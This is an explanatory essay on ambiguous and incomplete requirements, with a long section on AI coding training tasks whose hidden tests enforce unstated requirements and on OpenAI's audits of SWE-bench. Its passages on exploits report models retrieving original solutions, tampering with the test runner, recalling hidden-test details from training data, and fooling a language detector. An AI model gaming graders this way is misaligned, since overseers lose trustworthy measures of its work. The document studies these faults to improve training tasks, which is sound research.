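Some wording is left open on purpose, as in laws that require "reasonable" encryption, and a reviewer who makes it specific takes a decision away from whoever was meant to make it. Massey, Holtgrefe and Ghanavati (2017) say in *Modeling Regulatory Ambiguities for Requirements Analysis* that lawyers and policy makers regularly write this way, although it frustrates engineers who have to show that their software complies.

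Requirements writers may leave a point open because it is too early to decide. Berry and colleagues cite Joseph Goguen, who argued that ordinary language lets requirements develop gradually, so people need not settle trade-offs such as cost before exploring them. They also cite Mullery, who thought that some ambiguity and incompleteness may have to last into design and even implementation. A contract often sets a deadline for the specification, and very precise text takes more work to update when needs change.

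Other authors reject ambiguity because a misreading can be disastrous. According to Berry and colleagues, those who reject ambiguity mean poor wording, while those who tolerate it for a while mean missing information. This difference explains much of the dispute, since a team can postpone choosing the length of a period but gains nothing from an unclear sentence about returns.

It doesn't cover Goguen's other example, the "diplomatic" use of deliberate ambiguity to resolve conflicts, which he considered common in large government-financed projects. Parties who disagree can all sign a sentence that each reads in its own way. But the programmers can build only one of the readings, so the conflict comes back when the software is nearly finished.

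Courts may not tolerate this kind of openness either. In *Conscious Ambiguity*, Duhl discusses a merger agreement between United Rentals, an equipment leasing company, and the investment firm Cerberus. United Rentals asked a court to order that the deal go ahead, but the agreement's provisions seemed inconsistent on whether a court could do so. The judge refused because United Rentals had known that Cerberus didn't think the agreement allowed such an order, and had not been forthright about it. Duhl reads the decision as rejecting conscious ambiguity in contract drafting. The ruling concerned a merger, but many software development contracts include the requirements specification.

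An open point in a requirement does less harm when the text marks it as open. Berry and colleagues advise authors who don't yet know a fact to state that it needs investigation, so that readers know how uncertain it is and that somebody intends to settle it. The manager could write, "The period is 30 days until the accountant confirms it, by 1 May." Where the text leaves a choice to the designer, "in either direction" is enough. Neither note needs repair, but a reviewer can check that the accountant knows about the decision.

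### Interpretations beside a text nobody can rewrite

Engineers who work from a law cannot add clarifying words such as "in either direction" to it. Massey, Holtgrefe and Ghanavati propose that they build a model of the law alongside the models of their software. The engineers analyse the doubtful passages in the legal model, then link each interpretation to the requirements that depend on it. If a court or regulator later changes an interpretation, they can follow the links to find the affected parts of the design.

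Kempe, Semsar and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling, Analyzing and Communicating Regulatory Ambiguity*, turned the idea into a procedure with five steps. The engineer reads the text, marks a doubtful word or phrase, and creates a node for it, which is a box in a diagram. After arranging the nodes to show how the problems are related, the engineer presents the diagram to somebody else, such as a lawyer. Each node contains:

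- the text and the type of ambiguity, from the six-type list that the Massey studies used
- notes that explain the problem
- a severity from 1 to 5, for how much the answer affects the software design
- whether the lawmaker left the wording open intentionally
- whether a developer can write a specification without further clarification

For the log-off rule on health records, the node would quote "predetermined time of inactivity" and give the type as incompleteness. An engineer who believes the regulator wanted each hospital to choose the period would mark the openness as intentional. The engineer could also mark the rule as implementable, because the software can let the hospital set the period. A link would connect the node to the requirement for that setting. If the regulator later fixed a maximum of 15 minutes, the team could follow the link to the requirement it needs to change. Nodes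 marked as not implementable would go to a lawyer first.

Eleven graduate students with a background in software development tested the procedure on Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Each built a model alone with an online tool, and then groups of three or four tried to agree on a joint one. All eleven completed their own models, and two of the three groups produced a joint model. The third group was slower to find a way to compare the nodes, had technical trouble with its video calls and ran out of time.

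The students found it hard to choose a type. One of them called "legitimate grounds" a semantic ambiguity because people may interpret it differently. Vagueness seems a better fit, since the phrase has one broad meaning and no clear limit. The choice of type matters little if the notes explain the problem. A bigger weakness is that the groups did not show their models to an outside expert. The study shows that developers can write down their doubts about a law and often agree on them, but not whether a lawyer could use the result to give a clear answer.

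### Repairs that fix too much

Each repair that adds a detail also rules out some solutions. If nobody needed to rule them out, the requirement is now overspecified. For example, Tjong replaces "Data shall be presented graphically to the user" with a requirement that the system present the lending statistic to level A-users. The new sentence is easier to test, but if the author also wanted to show other data or serve other users, the repair has removed part of the requirement.

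Unnecessary details cost money even if they are harmless at first. If the export requirement said "oldest first" for no reason, a tester would reject a file that listed the newest record first, and a programmer would spend time reordering a file that the manager re-sorts anyway. When the shop later replaced its software, the new supplier would have to keep the order because nobody would remember that it didn't matter.

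Before adding a detail, a reviewer can check whether anyone would reject a product without it. The accountant would reject a completely empty file, so the headings belong in the requirement. Nobody would reject a file because of its sort direction, so the requirement can leave that open.

If only some solutions are unacceptable, it may be enough to add a statement that excludes them. Berry and colleagues call this an *inverse requirement*. Their example is a vending machine that offers "refreshing drinks", with an inverse requirement that it doesn't offer tea, coffee or alcohol. The operator can then choose among juices, water and soft drinks, and the requirement doesn't have to list them all.

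### What developers ask users

The shop's programmer can ask the manager in person, but developers of open-source software often receive requests from strangers on a public page where anybody can reply. In *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd*, K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025) looked at what happened to 50 such feature requests for Signal and Mastodon. Two annotators found defects in 34 of them: 12 were only ambiguous, 12 were only incomplete, and 10 were both.

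Developers did not ask for clarification in 39 of the 50 discussions. Since 16 requests had no defect, at least 23 of the 34 defective ones got no clarifying question. In many cases the developers didn't need an answer. They closed seven requests as duplicates, four because the feature already existed and three over privacy or legal concerns. They closed another five without giving a reason, so those users could not tell whether clearer wording would have helped.

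When developers did ask questions, they mostly asked what the user was trying to achieve and whether the idea was feasible. One asked whether a user had a specific Play Store rule in mind. Another asked, "What exactly do you mean by 'view from timeline'?", which the researchers count as a question about the user's goal, though it is also about wording. Developers rarely asked about technical details unless the user had brought them up, and hardly anyone discussed where a feature would appear on the screen.

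Developers describe their habits differently. For their other study, K C and colleagues interviewed seven Signal contributors, who all said that they first ask questions when a request is unclear. Two said they used to start coding without asking. The researchers had found 510 usable e-mail addresses of contributors, so the seven who took part may care about clear requests more than most. Contributors who write code may also behave differently from the people who close requests.

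The interviews help explain why so few questions concern wording. Five developers named a lack of detail as a common problem and five named missing information, but double meanings were not among the problems developers mentioned most. They usually asked "why" questions, such as why the user wants the feature or what problem it would solve.

One sample request was for a PDF viewer in Signal that would not connect to the internet "or do other nasty things". Five of the seven noticed that "nasty things" was vague, and four also questioned whether a PDF viewer belonged in Signal at all, which the annotators had not considered. It makes sense to ask that first, because defining "nasty things" is useless if the project will never build the viewer.

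There is less evidence about whether the questions get answers. K C and colleagues give no figure for how often a requester's reply settled the matter. In an early sample of 15 requests, seven had no comments, and many comments on the others were about something else, such as how useful the feature would be. Other users sometimes help, as when someone asked where Signal saved attachments and users of other phones worked out the folder. Completed requests took an average of 254 days at Mastodon and 599 days at Signal, and a developer who waits that long to ask may find that the requester has lost interest.

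A template can collect some of the answers before the user posts the request. Seven of the 50 requests followed a structured template, and they needed very little clarification. K C and colleagues recommend making templates compulsory, with fields for the problem, the expected behaviour and examples of use. Seven requests are too few to establish the effect, and people who fill in a template may be more careful writers anyway. Templates prevent omissions better than they prevent ambiguity. A field for "expected behaviour" would remind the shop manager to describe the empty export, but she could still write the ambiguous phrase "open orders and returns".

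Language models can draft clarifying questions. K C and colleagues gave GPT-4o the defects annotators had found, with an explanation of each, and asked it to write the questions. Two of the researchers judged the questions correct for all 40 cases of incompleteness and for 124 of 127 ambiguities. Writing questions about known defects was easier than finding the defects. When GPT-4o had to find incomplete requests itself, it flagged nearly every request, so a project that posted every question it generated would ask users for many details that no developer needs.

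## Training tasks whose grader enforces an unstated requirement

The developers of Signal and Mastodon could ask users what a request meant, though they often didn't. An AI system attempting a coding task in training usually has nobody to ask. A program accepts or rejects the finished work, so it also settles every question that the task's wording left open.

### How a coding task works

A coding task for an AI system usually has a written statement, a code repository (the files of a software project), a set of tests hidden from the system and a pass-or-fail reward. SWE-bench is a widely used collection of such tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task comes from an issue (a problem report) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The AI system receives the text of the issue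 and the repository as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. A program then runs the hidden tests. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the change resolves the issue, while the others passed before and should still pass. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test.

SWE-bench measures models, but AI developers build training tasks in much the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the Qwen team's method. The team takes a pull request (a proposed change to a project), separates the developers' fix from their tests for it, and returns the repository to its state before the change. In training, a model makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt earns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.

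The Qwen Team keeps a task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. This check confirms that the tests can detect the fix, but it can't reveal a requirement missing from the statement, because the developers knew what they wanted when they wrote the fix and the tests. The statement is often just an issue written for maintainers who knew the project and could reply. The Qwen Team notes that a statement's real meaning may depend on offline discussions, past conventions or the maintainers' expectations, and that some statements refer to private Slack conversations that the solver can't open.

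The tests don't help the solver either. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build whole repositories from scratch, the instructions tell the solver that a hidden test suite will run on the finished work and give a pass-or-fail reward, and that it must not look for the tests. The solver instead gets an "Interface Contract" that describes the behaviour it must implement. Tasks made from old issues usually have no such contract.

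A programmer who delivers the wrong export hears from the manager what was wrong with it. A solver in training only gets a 0, which doesn't show which of its choices the grader rejected. It can look for clues in the repository, but it has to guess anything it can't work out.

### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

Hiding the tests is fair in itself, because a solver that could read them might write code that only returns the expected answers. In *RELIC*, a study of teams of coding agents, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decided which tasks in the CooperBench benchmark were fair by the rule that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be."

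The researchers give the example of a task that asks for code to handle all valid JSON, a common text format for data. The grader may test the code on a JSON file that the solver has never seen. But if a task asks for JSON and CSV support and the grader also requires YAML, a third format, the grader enforces an unstated requirement. The researchers found exactly this fault in a CooperBench task. In another task, the statement asked for error handling, but the tests accepted only the message "Editing failed", which the statement did not mention.

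A new test input can amount to a new requirement if the solver had no reason to expect inputs of that kind. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on a particular language or region, addresses this in a task on Czech non-breaking spaces, which keep two words on the same line. The rules form a finite set, so the instruction gives a few patterns and some sample sentences, and the hidden sentences use patterns that the samples don't show. This is fair only if the instruction makes clear that the samples don't cover every pattern. In a task on German VAT rates, the exceptions come from legislation and no general rule predicts them, so the instruction specifies which version of the law applies and lists the products, and the tests stay within those limits.

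### Stated, inferable and open requirements

A solver is also responsible for some things the statement doesn't mention. If all the shop's other exports write dates in the same format, the new one should too. This is an *inferable requirement*, which a competent solver can work out from the task, the code and common convention. A point is *open* if neither the statement nor such reasoning settles it. When the grader accepts only one answer to an open point, that answer is a *hidden requirement*.

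| | The grader checks it | The grader doesn't check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated**, such as "from the last 30 days" | No defect | Weak grader: code that breaks the rule can pass |
| **Inferable**, such as the date format of the shop's other exports | No defect, provided that competent solvers would infer it | Weak grader: code that ignores the convention can pass |
| **Open**, such as the sort direction | Hidden requirement: code that fits the statement can fail | No defect: the solver has a free choice |

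Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe a sound task in terms of three sets of behaviour. T is the behaviour that the tests check, P is the behaviour that the prompt requires, whether it states it or implies it, and G is the behaviour of the reference solution. In a sound task,

T ⊆ P ⊆ G

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A hidden requirement is behaviour that belongs to T but not to P. The formula also helps to explain how such requirements arise. G is normally larger than P, because a reference solution has to sort the file in some direction even if the prompt allows either. Anyone who writes tests by looking at what the reference solution does can easily turn one of its arbitrary choices into a rule. Yao and colleagues set such tasks aside. They looked for incorrect solutions that had passed, so their results concern weak graders.

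The row for inferable requirements is the hardest to apply, because what a reader can infer depends on what the reader knows. One task that Yao and colleagues examined lets the user write output to a file with an entry such as "csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv". The reference solution also works if the file's path itself contains a colon, but many of the models' solutions don't, and the prompt doesn't mention the case. To decide whether a reader could infer such a requirement, the researchers use the models as stand-ins for readers. They write a new test for the unstated behaviour and count a model as skipping it if most of its passing solutions fail the new test. If more than half of the models skip it, they attribute the omission to the prompt and don't penalize any solution for it.

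They admit this is only a rough guide. A model may recognise a requirement and still ignore it because no test rewards it, or several models may misread the prompt in the same way. The opposite mistake is also possible, because models that know the original project from their training data may all supply a detail that a competent newcomer could never have worked out.

The table doesn't cover graders that contradict the statement. In one CooperBench task, the statement names a parameter `compress` but the tests call it `compression`, so a solver who follows the statement exactly will fail. The statement is complete and has one clear meaning, so the defect is an inconsistency. Choosing a reading or adding content would not fix it.

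### Two tasks with missing content

OpenAI describes two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench for which three experts independently reviewed every task to try to remove unfair ones.

The task pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of how code is organised. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which indicate what kind of value a variable should hold, and asked for "something like" `a : String` in the output. The developers' fix introduced a function named `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. Another programmer might give the function a different name, or add the new behaviour to an existing function. Pyreverse would then do what the user asked, but the test file would stop with an import error before running any tests.

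In the terms used for ordinary requirements, this task has a missing detail. The issue never gives the name `get_annotation`, and no phrase in it can be read as requiring that name. The user had no reason to supply it, since people who draw diagrams don't care what the functions are called. The issue was complete enough for the developers and became incomplete only when somebody paired it with tests that need the name. The grader is also overspecified, because it fixes a choice that should be left to the programmer. OpenAI calls such tests narrow.

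The task sympy-18199 comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form

xⁿ = a mod p

which means finding a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The issue points out that x = 0 is a solution whenever a is a multiple of p, and that the function leaves it out. For example, it should return 0 when a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17. A solver can add the missing root and do everything the statement asks.

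The developers' pull request fixed two other issues in the same function and, according to its summary, added support for composite moduli, where p is a product of smaller whole numbers, such as 15. The tests cover all three issues, but the task's statement includes only the one about the missing root. OpenAI calls such tests wide, and found that models often fix the missing root correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues. This statement is also missing content, and more of it, because it omits two whole requests. Even a solver who noticed that the function couldn't handle a composite modulus would have no reason to think that the task included fixing it.

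Tasks can also be ambiguous. One CooperBench task allows "colon or hyphen" as separators, which could mean that each separator may be either character or that all the separators in a string must be the same. Berry's sentence about the lights is ambiguous in the same way. A string with one colon and one hyphen is valid on the first reading, but the grader rejects it.

Du and colleagues call this a "specification ambiguity", their term for any point where several behaviours fit the statement but the grader accepts only one. That is what "underspecified" means here. Their term therefore also covers omitted cases that the task's author would have to decide, such as what should happen if a program tries to remove a filter that doesn't exist.

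### Twelve programs that fit one sentence

Suppose the statement of a training task is the shop manager's requirement, with a definite period in place of "recent":

> Export open orders and returns from the last 30 days, sorted by creation date.

The sentence still has its two readings and two sort directions, and a period with no records could produce an empty file, a file with only column headings or a message. Suppose also that the repository gives no clue about any of these points. The number of different programs that fit the sentence is then

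2 × 2 × 3 = 12

The tests accept only the combination in the reference solution, which might be open returns only, oldest first, with column headings. A solver that chooses each answer at random, with equal chances and independently of the others, will pass with a probability of

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12

or about 8%. This assumes that it writes the rest of the program without a mistake. If it makes eight attempts, the probability that they all fail is (11/12)⁸, which is about 0.50. In half of all such groups of attempts, a solver that does everything the sentence requires earns nothing.

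The three points are different kinds of defect. The difference matters to whoever repairs the task, but the grader gives a 0 for each.

Real models don't guess evenly, so several attempts by one model are likely to make the same choice. *SETA* (2026), a project that generates training tasks automatically, includes a task to write a script that archives a folder of projects and produces a JSON report. The instruction describes the report only in ordinary language, but the tests require four exact strings that it never mentions. All five of GPT-5.4's attempts failed the same two tests with identical errors, which suggests that the model made the same wrong guesses each time. The usual check with a reference solution missed the fault because one AI agent wrote both the solution and the tests, so the two agreed on the four strings.

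A model's habits can make a hidden requirement harder to notice or nearly impossible to meet. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each of the three questions about the export 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other answers. If the reference solution matches all three usual answers, the model passes 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, and the task looks sound. If the reference solution matches none of them, the probability of a pass is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. Eight attempts would then all fail more than 99% of the time, and the task would look very difficult. The Qwen Team found that low-quality tasks were much more common among tasks a model never solved than among those it solved in most attempts, and concluded that a low success rate alone does not show that a task is hard.

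### What a pass can reward

The effect on training depends on how the algorithm compares the attempts. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt a score relative to the other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Positive scores make an attempt more likely in future, and negative scores make it less likely. If all eight attempts at the export fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. The cost is the computing time.

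If one of the eight attempts passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing attempt gets a normalized score of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training then makes the seven failing programs less likely, although they all fit the task statement. The passing program may differ from them only in a lucky guess, such as sorting the oldest records first. A task that some attempts pass can therefore harm the model more than one that no attempt passes.

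The effect on other tasks depends on what the unstated requirements are. If some graders require the oldest records first and others the newest, the effects should largely cancel out. If most of the tasks come from projects with the same habits, the model may learn those habits as defaults, which would sometimes be useful. Learning the name `get_annotation` is unlikely to help with any task but its own.

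CooperBench gives a rough idea of how often such guesses succeed. Du and colleagues excluded 183 pairs of features from their scores as unfair, and their own system had a verdict on 144 of them. The system passed 5 of the 81 pairs with what they call a definite defect, such as an unpublished interface or message. It passed 16 of the other 63, where the usual problem was that several behaviours fitted the statement, and 371 of the 469 pairs they considered fair. This order is expected, since choosing among a few sensible behaviours is easier than guessing an exact name. But the excluded pairs may also have been harder in other ways, and the researchers may have been more likely to notice a fault where their system had failed.

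A solver can also pass by remembering the original project. The tests for django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the statement does not explicitly ask for. In its recorded reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that `edit_only` may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Django 4.1 did add the parameter. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had judged almost impossible, and takes this as a sign that the model had seen information about them in training.

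GPT-5.2 passed this task in an evaluation, so the pass did not change the model. In training, the same pass would earn the full reward and reinforce recall of what the developers did. A model that had never seen Django's release notes could not earn that reward, even if it were the better programmer.

The solver may also find an *exploit*, a way to pass without solving the task as intended. The Qwen Team looked for exploits in its model's attempts at training tasks. In about 4% of attempts, the model retrieved a copy or other trace of the original solution, and 72% of these attempts passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the program that runs the tests passed 41% of the time, in an environment that the team had already secured against obvious shortcuts. These figures cover all kinds of tasks and are only associations, since the model may search for the solution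 more often on some tasks than on others.

A hidden requirement makes honest attempts fail more often, so exploits account for a larger share of the passes. Suppose 2 attempts in 100 look up the original solution and always pass. If the other 98 pass 60% of the time on a task with no hidden requirement, lookups account for about 3% of all passes. On the export task, if honest attempts guess evenly among the options, lookups account for 20%. If an honest attempt has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing, they account for 98%, so nearly every attempt the algorithm reinforces on that task is a lookup.

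### What studies of faulty rewards show

A grader makes a *false negative* when it rejects a correct solution and a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong one. A grader that enforces an unstated requirement produces false negatives, because it rejects solutions that are correct according to the task statement. Several of the most reassuring results about how grading errors affect training come from errors that occur at random, whereas an unstated requirement rejects the same correct solutions every time.

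In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. With 20% of results reversed, the model's average score was within 1 percentage point of its score after normal training, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The researchers chose new reversals each time a problem came up, so a problem that misled the model once would probably give it the right signal next time. They state that their experiments do not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

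Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a theory of such errors. They combine the error rates into one number,

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. As long as J is above 0, the theory predicts that errors slow learning down but don't change where it ends. Below 0, training makes the model worse. A survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, adds that with limited training time random errors can also lower the final result. In its summary of the coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, normal training reached a score of 20.8. With J at 0.3, training reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

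If the model guesses evenly among the twelve combinations in the export task, the false negative rate is 11/12. If the grader also never accepts a wrong program, J is 1/12, and the theory predicts slow but successful learning. That prediction assumes all correct programs are equally likely to pass on any attempt, but here one combination always passes and the other eleven always fail. The model can learn which combination passes, but that isn't the same as learning to export records. The theory also requires the model to sometimes find a solution the grader accepts. If it never does, as is likely when the grader requires an unknown function name, Rad and colleagues predict that learning never starts.

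In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a grader designed to make errors in a fixed pattern. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and did almost as well as with a correct grader, but took longer. When it rejected every correct answer in English, the Qwen model began to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo, fooled the language detector by adding repetitive English words.

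Nobody had told these models that English was forbidden, so the ban was effectively a hidden requirement. The models could discover it because it applied to every question and their answers occasionally met it. Hidden requirements in coding tasks often differ between tasks, so a model has less chance to find a general way around them. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in a subject area, training can't improve the model there, because the model never receives a useful signal.

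Ordinary checkers of mathematics answers are a more realistic example. They often reject a correct answer because of its notation, which the question may not have specified. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. In the same study, using a small model to recheck rejected answers during training raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. This is direct evidence that real false negatives can lower the final score, although a recheck can more easily rescue an answer in the wrong notation than a program that lacks a function the tests import.

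Other results concern graders that accept wrong answers, so they bear only indirectly on hidden requirements. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept any answer that contained the word "python", the models learned to write useless code in place of arithmetic and their performance collapsed. When the grader accepted any answer with the word "Certainly", performance stayed stuck at a mediocre level. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared a real set of weak tests with a stronger set. The weak tests also erred consistently, accepting the same wrong programs each time. They raised training rewards by 8.37 points, but models trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better on new problems.

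The small difference Zhang found does not show that all recurring errors are harmless. The errors she tested rewarded wrong programs that the models had already produced before training, while a hidden requirement withholds reward from correct programs. Her experiment was also small, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps. False positives become directly relevant when a hidden requirement leads a model to exploit the grader, which then accepts an attempt that did not solve the task.

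The closest evidence comes from the Qwen Team, which trained one of its models with and without a filter that removed tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. With the filter, the model did better on the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removes several kinds of faulty task, so the improvement can't be attributed only to removing tasks with hidden requirements. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured how a grader's errors affect training on long coding tasks of this type. Most of the training experiments in their survey used mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

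## Checking a task set for unstated requirements

The Qwen Team's filter removed faulty tasks from a training set. To find tasks with hidden requirements, an auditor has to compare the tests with what the solver can see, because running the tests on the reference solution can't reveal those requirements.

### Auditing one task

To check the export task, whose statement is "Export open orders and returns from the last 30 days, sorted by creation date," the auditor starts with the tests, because an unstated requirement affects the solver's reward only if the tests enforce it. She lists every function, class and field that the tests use, every value, order, type and message they expect, and every input they supply. She can leave out the regression tests, which the old code already passes. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) use language models to make the same kind of list for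 coding benchmarks.

She then marks each item as stated, inferable or neither, and records her evidence. For a stated requirement, the evidence is a quotation. For an inferable one, it is a place in the code or a known convention. For an item that is neither, it is a correct program that the tests would reject.

| The tests check that | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| an order from 31 days ago is not in the file | "from the last 30 days" | Stated |
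| dates look like 2026-03-01 | The shop's other exports write dates this way | Inferable |
| closed returns are not in the file | A program that exports all returns also fits the sentence | Neither |
| the oldest record comes first | A program that puts the newest first also fits | Neither |
| an empty period gives a file with column headings | A program that shows a message also fits | Neither |
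| a function named `export_open_items` exists | A program with another function name also fits | Neither |

Next, she reads failed attempts at the task. If one meets the whole statement and fails only because it lists the newest record first, the grader has rejected a correct solution. Failed attempts can also reveal a check she overlooked, such as a test that expects a blank line at the end of the file. But as Aggarwal and Hu point out, a failure alone proves nothing, because the program may be wrong. Attempts that also break regression tests are less useful because they have other problems.

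Several other people should mark the same task without seeing her marks. Readers of ordinary requirements often disagree about defects, and auditors will too. The evidence helps settle these disagreements. If one reviewer calls the sort order inferable and another doesn't, the second can ask the first to show where in the repository a solver would find it. If nobody can settle the point, the audit should record the task as uncertain. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, recommend that benchmark reports keep these uncertain judgments.

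### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI carried out two large audits of this kind in 2026, the first of SWE-bench Verified and the second of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks that also come from changes to real projects. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit.

| | SWE-bench Verified, February | SWE-bench Pro, July |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
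| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts | An automated filter flagged them |
| Reviewers for each task | At least six engineers | Five engineers and, separately, AI agents supervised by a researcher |
| Faulty tasks | 82 | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to the agent review |

In the Verified audit, a second team checked every problem that an engineer reported. Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) were faulty. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the Pylint task with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked functions that the statement didn't mention, as in the SymPy task, and 5.1% had other faults.

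The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which a model often failed, and a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model fail more often. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. It is probably higher, because a task can have a hidden requirement that most models happen to meet. The choice of tasks also made a large difference in Aggarwal and Hu's automated check, which flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 public systems solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of them solved.

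For Pro, the filter used each task's statement, its tests and some models' attempts. AI agents then examined each of the 286 flagged tasks several times. They could run the tests, open the project's files and study how attempts had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. Meanwhile, the engineers judged each task from the statement, the tests and the reference solution before seeing any of the automated analysis. They sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review.

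The agent review found 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken and the engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two figures as about 30%. When the agent review put a task in a category, the engineers' categories overlapped with it 74% of the time. The engineers gave a task several labels more often than the agents did, and they chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

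Both reviews started from the same filter, so neither shows how many of the 445 unflagged tasks are faulty. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not their most common label for any of them. This could mean that the filter was accurate or that people who expect a fault tend to find one. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The 30% also covers more than hidden requirements. OpenAI used four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, tests that check too little and so let bad solutions pass, and misleading prompts that point the solver towards the wrong behaviour. Only the first two concern requirements that the statement leaves out. OpenAI nevertheless considered the faults serious enough to withdraw its February recommendation to use Pro.

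### Blaming the test or the text

OpenAI changed its terms between the two audits. According to footnotes in its second report, "underspecified prompts" were previously "wide tests", and "overly strict tests" were "narrow tests". The first change locates the defect in the prompt instead of the tests, although the mismatch between them is the same. In the SymPy task, the tests covered three issues and the statement described one. Removing the tests for the other two issues or adding those issues to the statement could correct this.

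A mismatch between the statement and the tests doesn't show which is wrong. If the task's author wanted solvers to add support for composite moduli, the statement is incomplete. If she wanted only the missing root, the tests require too much. The same is true of narrow tests, since the Pylint test would be fair if the statement mentioned `get_annotation`. An auditor can therefore record what the tests require but the statement omits, and leave the choice of repair to whoever decides the task's purpose.

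The change of terms also makes totals harder to compare, because "underspecified" may cover different things in different audits. The new definition of an underspecified prompt includes only requirements that a solver could not reasonably infer, a condition absent from OpenAI's definition of wide tests. Aggarwal and Hu put all these mismatches under overspecified tests, while Du and colleagues call many of theirs specification ambiguities.

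### What a solver could have worked out

Whether a solver can infer an unstated requirement often depends on the repository, so OpenAI gave its agents the project's files. It wanted them to separate *reasonable ambiguity*, which a solver can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions, from *true underspecification*, which remains after that search. For example, a test may expect a type of error that the statement doesn't name, but a solver could infer it if the neighbouring functions all raise that type for similar input.

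An auditor searching the code for a convention has seen the tests, so she knows what to look for and the solver does not. She may see a convention in a single old function that happens to put the oldest record first, although a solver would have no reason to. It helps to ask what a solver would conclude from all the similar code in the project, including counterexamples.

Yao and colleagues avoid some of this hindsight by counting how many models skip an unstated requirement, and they blame the prompt if more than half do. Before the count, an AI agent tries to quote a clause of the prompt that states the requirement. If it can, any program that fails the researchers' new test for it is wrong, no matter how many others fail it too. For an unstated requirement q, the share of models that skip it is

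ρ(q) = models that skip q / models with at least one passing solution

The researchers count models instead of individual solutions so that a model with many attempts doesn't dominate the result.

With six models, a single model's result can change how a requirement is classified. A requirement that three models skip has a ρ of 0.5 and counts as inferable, but if a fourth skips it, ρ rises to 0.67 and the omission is attributed to the prompt. Three of the six were versions of Claude Opus and two were versions of GPT-5. Models from one developer may well share habits, which would make the number of independent readers smaller than six.

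By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote every task from scratch, had at least one requirement the prompt left unclear. So did 3 of 13 tasks from a second benchmark and both tasks from a third. The unclear requirements came from the new tests, so they don't cause the official tests to reject correct solutions. They would become hidden requirements if somebody added the new tests to the grader.

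An auditor applying the rule to an existing grader also needs failed attempts, because every passing solution meets all the requirements that the official tests check, so ρ would always be 0 among the passes. She could take the attempts that look correct apart from the doubtful check and count the models that usually fail it.

Yao and colleagues describe two DeepSWE tasks in detail. The first requires a flag called `is_following_end` in a program that displays a scrolling log. The flag could mean that the user is viewing the end of the log, or that the user is viewing the end and automatic scrolling is on. The readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 solutions they audited implemented the first reading, but the reference solution implemented the second. This is an ambiguity that one sentence defining the flag would resolve.

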